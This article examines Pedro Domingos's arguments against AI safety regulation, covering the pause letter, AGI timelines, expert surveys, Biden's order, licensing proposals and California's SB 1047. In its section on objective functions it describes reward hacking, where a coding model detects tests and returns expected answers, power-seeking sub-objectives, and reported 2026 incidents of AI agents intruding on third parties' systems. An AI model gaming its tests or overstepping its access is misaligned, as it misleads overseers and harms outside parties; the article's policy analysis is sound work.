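# Pedro Domingos's opposition to AI safety regulation

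## Who Pedro Domingos is and why he opposes regulating AI

Pedro Domingos (born in Lisbon in 1965) is a machine-learning researcher and professor emeritus of computer science and engineering at the University of Washington, which he joined in 1999. In his field he is known for Markov logic networks, which combine logic with probability by giving each logical rule a weight, so that a situation that breaks the rule becomes less probable rather than impossible. Outside the field he is known for *The Master Algorithm* (2015), which divides AI researchers into five "tribes", each with its own method of learning, and argues that human-level intelligence will require unifying the five methods. In 2024 he published *2040: A Silicon Valley Satire*, a novel that ridicules Big Tech and American politics. *ChatGPT runs for president*, a London Futurists interview about the novel, introduced him as "a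 trenchant critic" of exaggerated claims about today's AI and of calls to constrain it.

Domingos argues that AI safety laws address largely imaginary risks, slow useful work and protect large companies. He has made this case mostly in interviews, podcasts and short posts on X.

The risk in dispute is usually existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Lawmakers can address it by regulating AI models or their applications, and Domingos accepts rules on applications but rejects rules on models. Model-level regulation places duties on whoever builds or releases a general AI model, whatever people later use it for. For example, a law might require developers to test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) for dangerous abilities before release. Application-level regulation governs a particular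 use, such as medical diagnosis, hiring or driving. If a hospital adapts a general model to read X-rays, application-level rules require the hospital or its supplier to show that the X-ray reader works, but they don't apply when the same model writes poems. Model-level rules bind the developer before either use exists.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, described "an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. Domingos replied on Twitter that the letter was "an April Fools' joke that came out a few days early".

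He explained his reasons at length twice that year. In April he gave an interview to the London Futurists podcast, and Chace, one of its hosts, wrote up the interview in *Should AI research be paused?* He also took part in a debate on *The Agenda*, a programme of the Canadian broadcaster TVO, against Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto who had signed the letter, and Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the company Gladstone AI. The Rotman School of Management printed a condensed text of the debate.

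Domingos said on the podcast that the alarm was far out of proportion to what existing systems could do. He found this mistake understandable in lay people but shocking in experts. He ridiculed the fear that chatbots would bring down civilisation with misinformation or destroy all jobs in the near term. He also thought it absurd to expect experts and regulators to make AI safe in six months, when people still disagree about how to regulate the internet after more than half a century.

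That is a fair objection to the six months but a poor argument for waiting, because if societies need decades to agree on rules, they should start before the danger is obvious. Hadfield drew this lesson from cars, which began with almost no regulation and took about 50 years to get a full regulatory structure. She doubted that anyone could risk releasing AI first and working out the rules later.

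### How far off human-level AI is

Domingos is impatient with the letter largely because he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human) is probably far off. Asked when it will arrive, he answers "a hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude", or between ten years and a thousand. He told Chace that it could conceivably arrive within ten years, but that this was about as likely as his being struck by lightning. He also said that none of the five tribes had a clear path to matching people's ability to recognise many breeds as dogs after seeing a couple of pictures of one breed.

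He had been just as firm two years earlier in *The Hype, the Hope, and the Practical Realities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an interview with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He said AI had come "a thousand miles, but there's a million more to go". He also said that deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies today's chatbots, would, at least in its existing form, reach a ceiling "far below AGI".

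Later developments have weakened this judgement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published in September, describes leaps within a single year in autonomy, cyber capability and AI's capacity to speed up AI research. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Domingos's comparison with lightning no longer holds, though his interval of ten to a thousand years could still prove right, since its near end falls in 2033. But so wide an interval could never have settled whether to regulate now, because that depends almost entirely on how much probability one gives to the near end.

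He does not appear to have replaced the figure. In November 2024, Domingos and Casado (2024) discussed the cost of frontier models in *The Best Way to Achieve AGI Is to Invent It*, and Domingos predicted that reaching AGI would not take a trillion dollars. He was predicting a cost rather than a date, but the prediction still bears on regulation. Harris had argued in the TVO debate that the enormous processing budgets of advanced AI give governments some control over who can build it. If Domingos is right about the cost, governments have less control than Harris supposed. Eye on A.I. billed Domingos as explaining "the missing link" in an April 2025 interview, *Can AI Ever Reach AGI?* (2025), which suggests that he still thought something was missing.

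### The objective function and the checking argument

In 2021, Domingos called his second reply to the fear of losing control "ultimately more important" than the first. It would hold even if AGI were imminent.

Domingos's argument begins with the objective function, the measure of success that developers set and train a learning system to maximise. In the TVO debate, he called this the steering wheel of AI. He conceded that nobody can predict exactly what a learning system will do, but said that whatever it does serves the function people chose. He quoted Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta: "AIs don't want anything." In his remarks to ITIF, he drew a comparison with DNA, which understands nothing about plants and animals yet controls creatures far more intelligent than itself.

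Domingos grants that an AI may develop sub-objectives that nobody wrote, but he thinks people can guard against these by checking its outputs. He says AI deals with what computer scientists call NP-complete problems, for which finding a solution takes exponential time but checking one takes only polynomial time. (Most theorists believe the claim about finding solutions, but nobody has proved it.) He argues that people can therefore let a machine of any intelligence search for solutions while they do the easier work of checking its outputs for violations of the constraints they set. He told Chace that "powerful AI does not imply loss of control by us humans".

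Exam timetabling is an example of what he means. Suppose a school must fit 40 exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two at once. There are 3<sup>40</sup> possible timetables, about 12 quintillion, and no known method is fast on every such problem. To check a finished timetable, a clerk only has to confirm that no pupil is taking both exams in any pair that shares a slot, and 40 exams make at most 780 pairs. Similarly, a mathematical proof may take decades to find, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a simple program can check it line by line.

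Harm can be easier to prove than harmlessness. Suppose a program reads a 64-bit input. If one input makes it delete the user's files, anyone can confirm the harm by running the program on that input. Proving that no input does so means ruling out all 2<sup>64</sup> of them, some 18 quintillion, and there is no known general shortcut. Complexity theorists put "a harmful input exists" in the class NP and "no harmful input exists" in the class co-NP, and most believe that statements in co-NP don't always have short proofs. Engineers can prove particular programs safe, usually by writing them with the proof in mind and stating exactly what counts as harm. But nobody can state exactly what would count as harm in a long piece of advice about a company's strategy or a patient's treatment, and the results may take years to appear. The easy checking that Domingos describes works for problems with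 a precise test of success, while the fear of losing control is mostly about problems without one.

He also suggested to Chace that checking whether AI systems still follow their objective functions might one day be the full-time job of most humans. That is a surprising amount of labour for the easy half of the problem, though it is not an outright contradiction, because each check could be easy and there could be a vast number of them.

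Harris pressed the point about sub-objectives. Researchers who study what he called power-seeking argue that a system trained towards almost any goal does better if it keeps its options open, so more capable systems will increasingly act on that incentive. This could happen without emotion or a wish to dominate, so LeCun's remark does not refute the argument. Domingos replied in the debate, "I just have a hard time taking all of this seriously."

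His two stronger premises, that people choose the goal and that the system then pursues it, also do not rule out harm. According to London Futurists' *Against pausing AI research*, topics in the podcast interview included the "King Midas problem" of an objective that looks attractive but turns out to be dangerous, and the counterexample of humans who pursue goals contrary to their genetic drives. This counterexample is a problem for the comparison with DNA, because people invented contraception even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

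The two problems combine in the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so in practice the grader stands in for the objective function. If the grader wrongly gives some outputs high scores, training makes those more common too, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a fixed set of tests, the model can earn full marks with a program that detects the tests and returns the expected answers without doing the task. This is far from escaping control, but it matters for Domingos's position because he relies on checks. Once developers use a check in training, a good result may mean only that the model has learned to pass it.

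People can examine a timetable before anyone uses it, but when an AI agent acts on live computers, its output is the act itself, and inspecting it afterwards is too late to prevent it. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, refers to several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on third parties' systems.

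### Whether AI researchers share the alarm

In the TVO debate, Domingos said that "most AI researchers do not think AI poses an existential threat." Harris replied with a poll in which 48 per cent of researchers put the probability of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and asked who would board a plane if half its engineers gave it those odds.

The standard survey dates from October 2023, a few months later. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses the survey as the benchmark for expert opinion. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent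 and severe disempowerment" of the species, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, a range that includes Harris's figure.

Domingos is right if he means that most researchers do not expect a catastrophe, but a median estimate of one chance in twenty does not support the claim that most see no threat worth a policy. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the survey, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the question encouraged "baseless speculation" without naming any mechanism.

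A larger survey from University College London seems more favorable to Domingos. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, counted about 3% who named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned some form of misuse or overuse, which fits Domingos's preference for rules on applications. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can think extinction 5% likely and still name misinformation as the greatest worry. But the London figures count against his claim that the bigger worry, for him "and most AI researchers", was the harm that needless restrictions would do. Only 4.0% of respondents mentioned regulation, including those who wanted more of it, and another 1.0% feared that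 progress would slow.

Neither sample is ideal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the response rates were 15% for the survey by Grace and colleagues and 4% for the London one, though AI Impacts ran the first and is hardly neutral. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a later survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, the policy Domingos had called hysterical.

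Domingos also explained the alarm by saying that the most hysterical people are those "furthest from actually using it in practice". He described Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google and begun to warn of the danger, as a great researcher but "a bit other-worldly". By 2026 this explanation had become hard to maintain. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who see "a real risk" that capabilities outrun human control, include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In September CBS News quoted a senior Anthropic employee in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. There is even some evidence for the opposite pattern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. That could be because the literature persuades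 its readers, or because worried people are the ones who read it.

### Stupid AI and the cost of delay

Domingos accepts that AI can do harm. He said in the debate that the biggest problem today is incompetent AI that makes "consequential decisions that hurt people", and he gave Chace the examples of who gets a loan and who goes to jail. In his view, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had been trained on the entire web and was still stupid. His slogan is "Stupid AI is unsafe AI", and he concludes that a pause would preserve the danger it was meant to remove.

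This is sensible for errors of competence, since a better model misjudges fewer loan applicants. But the other near-term risk he lists is bad actors, and more intelligent AI helps them too. Dawn Song, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that frontier agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software, which without safeguards could enable cyberattacks at scale. Domingos's answer is for the right side to win an arms race. He argues that criminals will improve their AI whatever anyone else does, so a pause by responsible developers would be like forbidding better police cars while the robbers buy faster ones. The comparison works if defenders get the new models first, or at least gain as much from them as attackers do, but he gave no argument that they will.

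Domingos also argues that delaying AI harms people. If AI is going to cure cancer, he asked in the debate, "do we want to have the cure years from now or yesterday?" Hadfield agreed about the benefits but pointed out that medical research is regulated, with clinical trials and procedures for deciding which treatments reach patients. Domingos rejected that model. He said that drug approval is "costing lives" and that the US Food and Drug Administration itself understands that it has to change. In his view, it is right to regulate cars, planes and the nuclear industry, but regulating AI would be more like regulating quantum mechanics or mechanical engineering.

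People do die when a good drug is approved slowly, but they also die when a bad one is approved quickly, and Domingos did not estimate which harm is greater. He could have argued better that regulators approve a particular drug for a particular condition and leave chemistry alone, which is application-level regulation in his own sense. The comparison with quantum mechanics is weaker, because a frontier model has a maker, a release date and millions of users, and in those respects it resembles an engine more than a science. The dispute has changed little since. Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, quotes one of the so-called godfathers of AI asking for AI to be treated like "other critical technologies" such as medicine and aviation.

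Domingos's favourite comparison is the car. He said a driver needs the steering wheel and the pedals, but can leave understanding the engine to the mechanic. But drivers can do this because the mechanic does understand the engine. The signatories of the pause letter were complaining that nobody understands large models in that way.

### What he would have instead

Domingos told the TVO audience that people "can regulate — and should and do regulate — specific applications of AI", but that "regulating AI itself doesn't make sense". He added that because nobody has yet built a real AI, rules written in advance are almost certain to be wrong.

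Domingos would rather expose the models themselves to the public than have them supervised. He praised OpenAI for putting its systems in the hands of everybody, "so everybody can find the bugs", because he thinks more complex systems need more people to look at them. He believes a committee of experts would find fewer bugs. This approach works for faults that ordinary users notice and the developer can then fix, but a user who discovers how to get a model's help with a cyberattack has no reason to report the bug.

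Domingos's most unusual proposal in the TVO debate was that the government should have its own AIs to police "the AIs of the Googles and the Amazons". He argued that fixed regulations cannot keep up, so the state needs something as adaptive as the companies have. He cited financial markets, where AI already monitors compliance, as an early example. Hadfield agreed that regulating AI will take AI, but she first wanted a national registry, a mild form of model-level regulation in which developers would disclose basic facts about their models to the government, much as owners register cars. The two proposals are more compatible than the debate suggests, since a government's AI cannot police systems the government does not know about.

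Domingos himself had once gone further in that direction. In 2021 he told ITIF that nobody could specify how to regulate AI, even in a 1,000-page bill, because the technology moves too fast. He proposed that lawmakers instead write constraints "that we, as a society, decide" for the objective functions of AIs to satisfy, and leave the rest to the government's AIs. He also said government had "a very important role" in monitoring the technology companies. A legal constraint on what developers may train a system to maximise could apply while they are building a general model, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

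All this seems to conflict with the title of an August 2024 podcast episode, Machine Learning Street Talk's *AI should NOT be regulated at all!* (2024), which appears in quotation marks next to his name. The show notes are milder, describing his "skepticism about current AI regulation efforts" and his wish for faster development. It is unconfirmed whether he said the sentence in the roughly six minutes the episode spends on regulation, and producers choose titles to attract listeners. If he did say it, he may have used "AI" as he did in 2023, to mean the technology rather than its uses, in which case his position had not changed. Taken literally, the sentence would mean he no longer supported rules even for medical AI and self-driving cars, but the show notes contain no sign of that.

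## Licensing and the Biden executive order of 2023

Less than two months after the pause letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate on 16 May 2023 and asked for model-level regulation. According to the transcript in HYGO News' *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*, he wanted a new government body to license AI projects above a set level of capability, with the power to withdraw a licence later. He also asked for audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself onto outside computers.

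The other witnesses were Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The Decoder reported that all three supported licences for models above a certain level of risk. But Montgomery also asked for regulation "at the point of risk", which sounds more like the rules on applications that Domingos accepts.

Altman only outlined the idea. Markus Anderljung and colleagues developed it two months later in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). The group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Gillian Hadfield, Domingos's opponent in the TVO debate. They proposed regulating only highly capable general models that might have abilities dangerous to public safety. Developers of such models would assess the risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, base the release decision on the results,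 and keep watching for new dangers afterwards. A regulator could enforce these standards by punishing breaches or by requiring a licence in advance, as governments do in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing. The group discussed a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one.

A regulator that licenses deployment can test a finished model, but one that licenses development has to judge the developer's security, staff and plans, because there is no model to test yet. Domingos argues that rules written before anyone has built a real AI will almost certainly be wrong, and this objection is therefore stronger against a development licence.

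### What the order required

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report on their largest AI models but did not create any licence. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The reporting duty applied above a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations used to train a model, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the trained models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

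The executive order gave nobody the power to refuse permission for a release, so a company could report alarming test results and still release the model. Biden described a stricter rule in his *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), saying that companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used". Anyone who heard only the speech could reasonably have thought he was announcing a licence requirement.

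Much of the rest concerned applications. Biden mentioned guidance for landlords on bias in AI tools, a safety programme for AI in health care and labels for AI-generated content. Under Domingos's own distinction, these are the kind of regulation he accepts in principle.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. The new order imposed no reporting requirements on developers.

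Domingos is not known to have commented on Altman's proposed licence or Biden's order. His opposition to them is inferred from his general rejection of rules on models, though the inference is safe for the licence and the order's reporting duty.

### What other critics said about it

Other researchers objected to the order on grounds close to Domingos's. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, wrote that "the right place to regulate AI is at the application layer". Jim Fan of the chip company Nvidia agreed and gave an example of what a compute threshold misses. Someone could download a small object detector, train it to classify people by ethnicity and mount it with a gun on a robot dog. The result would be a killing machine that needed only a tiny fraction of the computing used for a large language model.

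Fan is right that compute is a poor measure of what a narrow weapon can do, but his example doesn't show that rules on applications are enough for general models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the order, replied that once a model is capable enough, its applications follow. He was thinking especially of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once such a model is public, a government that wants to control its uses has to watch possibly millions of users, which Mowshowitz thought would be far more intrusive than watching a few enormous training runs. Domingos's proposal for government AIs that police other AIs is a partial answer, but he aimed it at large companies, and it would have to be greatly extended to cover private computers.

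Mowshowitz was also struck by how little there was in the order for critics to attack. He described it as "almost entirely calls for government reports", most of which officials would have to write. One opponent had called it a limit on how much mathematics Americans may do, and others promised lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought much of this was unhinged. The text of the order supports his view, although Biden's speech makes the critics' reaction somewhat more understandable.

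### How a rule can protect large companies

Domingos's charge that safety laws protect large companies is one of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to their own advantage. Other opponents of safety regulation have explained how this would work, and the economics doesn't depend on who makes the charge.

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose every developer covered by a rule must spend $5 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 25% for a start-up with $20 million. If the start-up was making a profit of $3 million a year, it now loses $2 million. Suppose five such start-ups close and the large company gains a fifth of their combined sales of $100 million. If half of that $20 million is profit, the large company gains $10 million, twice what it spends on compliance, so it could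 sensibly ask for the rule even if the rule made nobody safer.

Having to get a licence delays a new company's first sale. If approval takes six months, a company with no other product and costs of $1.5 million a month spends $9 million before it can sell anything, while its established rivals keep selling the models they already have. A licence also lets the regulator decide who may compete, which gives those rivals a reason to lobby it. In Econlib's version of the argument, OpenAI could "reduce the number of firms entering the market by government fiat" instead of continuing to out-innovate its competitors.

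Fortune (2023) pointed out that open-weight developers would struggle under a licensing regime because they cannot limit what people do with a model or stop them from removing its safeguards, so their problem with licensing may not be financial. Whether this is a flaw in licensing depends on how dangerous the model is. If the model could help someone attack a power grid, licensing would serve its purpose by keeping it off the internet, even though OpenAI would also profit.

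According to Fortune, Altman acknowledged to Senator Peter Welch at the hearing that large companies might design rules only they could meet, and said this would be undesirable. He also said he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects.

### Thresholds and cheaper computing

Supporters of model-level rules reply that a threshold exempts small firms. The reply is strong for Biden's order, which set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If it averaged 40% of that, a training run at the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. The start-up in the example would fall far below the threshold. For a company that crossed it, even the full $5 million would be less than 4% of the cost of one run, and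 a report costs much less than a programme of audits.

When Biden signed the order, no company was known to have trained a model that large. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who favour openness in AI, noted that the threshold was well above any open-source project so far and that the order required no licences. They thought the order was, on balance, good news for openness.

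Ng answered that "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch." If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the $140 million run costs about $9 million after a decade, and a fixed threshold that once covered only the largest companies begins to cover start-ups. Any law with a fixed numerical threshold has this weakness. Biden's order addressed it by making its figures provisional and requiring the Commerce Department to update them regularly.

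Whether an updated threshold should be higher or lower is less clear. Mowshowitz argued that better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a model at the threshold becomes more dangerous each year and the government might need to lower it. Ng was concerned with how many firms a fixed threshold would cover, and Mowshowitz with what their models could do. If a model's danger depends on its abilities, a small company that builds a dangerous one should face the same tests as Google. But if the danger depends on how far the model exceeds everyone else's defences, the threshold should rise as those defences improve. The falling price of computing does not show which of these the danger depends on.

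*211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* called the order "a clear case of regulatory capture". But The Washington Times (2023) reported that NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, attacked it as "red tape" that could stall innovation. Companies can disagree with their trade group, and not every large company has the same interests. Still, if the order favoured large companies, it is odd that a group they fund opposed it.

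### Whether mild rules grow

Ng also objected more generally that governments' reporting requirements tend to become more burdensome over time. On this view, even a harmless reporting requirement gives officials definitions, staff and a list of companies, which make each new duty easier to add than the last. Mowshowitz granted that this often happens, and named environmental review and research ethics boards as examples, but he didn't think it justified doing nothing about a technology that might kill everyone.

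The order's history is mixed evidence on whether AI regulation, once started, expands and becomes hard to reverse. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which looks like the start of an expansion. But the department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Duties created by executive order are easy to remove, so the revocation is little evidence of how hard a statute would be to repeal.

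Requests for regulation have grown. In June 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the measures safety advocates had so far sought, such as transparency laws, "are not enough". An opponent of regulation could have predicted this in 2023, but Amodei's reason was that frontier models had proved able to threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. Ng's argument implies that rules will grow even if the danger stays the same, so a case in which the danger also grew cannot confirm it.

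### Anthropic and the dispute of 2026

Domingos attacked Anthropic on X in October 2025 and posted about it again in November. The October post accused the company of ideology, not regulatory capture. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of regulatory capture through fear-mongering the same month. The two charges imply different behaviour, though people often conflate them. A company seeking capture wants rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, while an ideological company may want rules that hurt itself most.

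Altman's record shows how hard it is to infer motives from policy positions. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate and warned against regulations that could "slow down" the United States in its race with China, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*. Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, called the change an about-face. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, described it as a pivot to opposing all meaningful regulation. If Altman had supported licensing to shut out competitors, he gave it up just as cheap Chinese models were increasing competition. By late 2026 he was asking for limits again.

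On 30 November 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law that goes well beyond Biden's order. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block its release and even its training.
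- Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
- A further limit would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block is similar to the licence Altman proposed in 2023, except that the developer may go ahead if the regulator does nothing, whereas under a licence it must wait for approval.

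Sacks, by now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). This is the mechanism in the worked example, and it applies well to audits and embedded evaluators but badly to the waiting period, which most hurts whoever has the most capable model by giving competitors time to catch up. Anthropic is one of the companies with most to lose from the waiting period, unless the industry-wide limit also stops those competitors from overtaking.

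Amodei's defenders often answer the charge by vouching for people's motives. O'Callahan (2026) wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew who had signed the July letter was sincere. They may well be, but sincere people can still ask for a rule that drives small firms out of business. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. This problem is plainer in the voluntary accord that the leading companies signed at the White House on 29 September, which, according to Wheeler (2026) in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, leaves them free to define the scope of their own oversight.

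The details of a bill matter more here than anyone's sincerity. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly says regulation should spare smaller companies away from the frontier. In October 2026, however, Sacks objected that a bill written by Anthropic set its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Biden's figure. At the prices used above, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a leaked draft, apparently of the same bill, that would let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.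 Start-ups above the threshold could still have to pay for compliance even if the government never blocked a model.

Sacks also said that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", so a higher threshold would meet much of his October objection. Domingos is not known to have commented on the bill or on Amodei's five principles, but he has objected since 2023 to rules on models of any size, and a higher threshold would not remove that objection.

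## California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that went much further than Biden's order, which only required companies to report. It would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August 2024 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9. (Early reports give other Assembly counts, such as 45 to 15 in Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024).) Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

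### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further on new data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation, and the agency could not have changed them.

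The duties concerned "critical harm" that a model caused or "materially" enabled. The term included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

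A developer's duties began before the model existed:

1. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering and build the ability to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety plan, publish it with any secrets blacked out, and put senior staff in charge of following it. The plan had to describe tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown.
2. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.
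3. From 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior executive had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the company had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers could take their concerns to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, and the company could not retaliate. This protection also covered warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill.

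The attorney general would have enforced the bill in court. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a training run that cost $139 million, the maximum penalties would have been about $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for later ones. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders, and the bill did not require anyone to have been harmed before a court issued an order.

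Wiener had softened the bill on 15 August in response to criticism from the industry. An earlier version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to which developers would report, and made false statements to that office perjury. The August amendments removed both provisions. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, and dropped penalties for violations that had neither caused harm nor created an imminent threat. The amendments kept the Board of Frontier Models, but its main job was to approve the yearly regulations.

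### What Domingos said in 2024

Two long podcast interviews with Domingos came out around this time. Machine Learning Street Talk released its episode three days before the Assembly vote, with show notes that list his views on AI regulation and "why he believes it's misguided". Eye on A.I. (2024) released another the day after the veto, with a segment of nearly eight minutes on "AI Governance and the Kill Switch Debate". According to those notes, he sees AI as a tool to amplify human intelligence, not an existential threat.

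SB 1047 does not appear in either set of notes, and Domingos is not known to have commented by name on the bill or on the law California passed a year later. By mid-September, 228 people, including Yann LeCun, had signed the *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill, but Domingos had not.

His novel *2040*, which he discussed in both interviews, is a satire about an election and a poor guide to his views on audits and civil penalties. One of its presidential candidates is an AI called Prezibot, and Eye on A.I. describes the story as raising questions about the flaws of AI systems and of human decision-makers. Another segment of that episode concerns a crowdsourced "PreziBot 2.0", which fits his belief that a large public finds more faults than a committee of experts does. A test of his case against SB 1047 has to start instead from the general objections he made in 2021 and 2023.

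### Models, uses and reasonable care

Domingos's objection to model-level regulation applies to almost the whole bill, since its first duties took effect before a model had any users. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that many opponents made the same complaint at the time.

But application-level rules work because hospitals, banks and carmakers want to stay in business and will mostly obey them. Someone who uses a model to make a nerve agent is already breaking the law and will not apply for approval first. For the weapons and cyberattacks in the bill's definition, the developer is often the last party before the attacker that can be expected to take precautions. Domingos has a better case where a model does harm while acting with little oversight, because a known company has usually deployed it, and a rule on running power grids or trading shares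 could bind that company directly.

Domingos's objection that rules written in advance will be wrong applied less to SB 1047 than to most laws, because it required developers to write their own safety plans and review them every year. The bill itself mainly fixed a list of disasters and a duty of reasonable care, which is an old idea. In its analysis of an early version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed to an existing law that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. A developer whose negligence helped cause a disaster might have faced a lawsuit under that law anyway, but the bill added duties that applied before a disaster happened.

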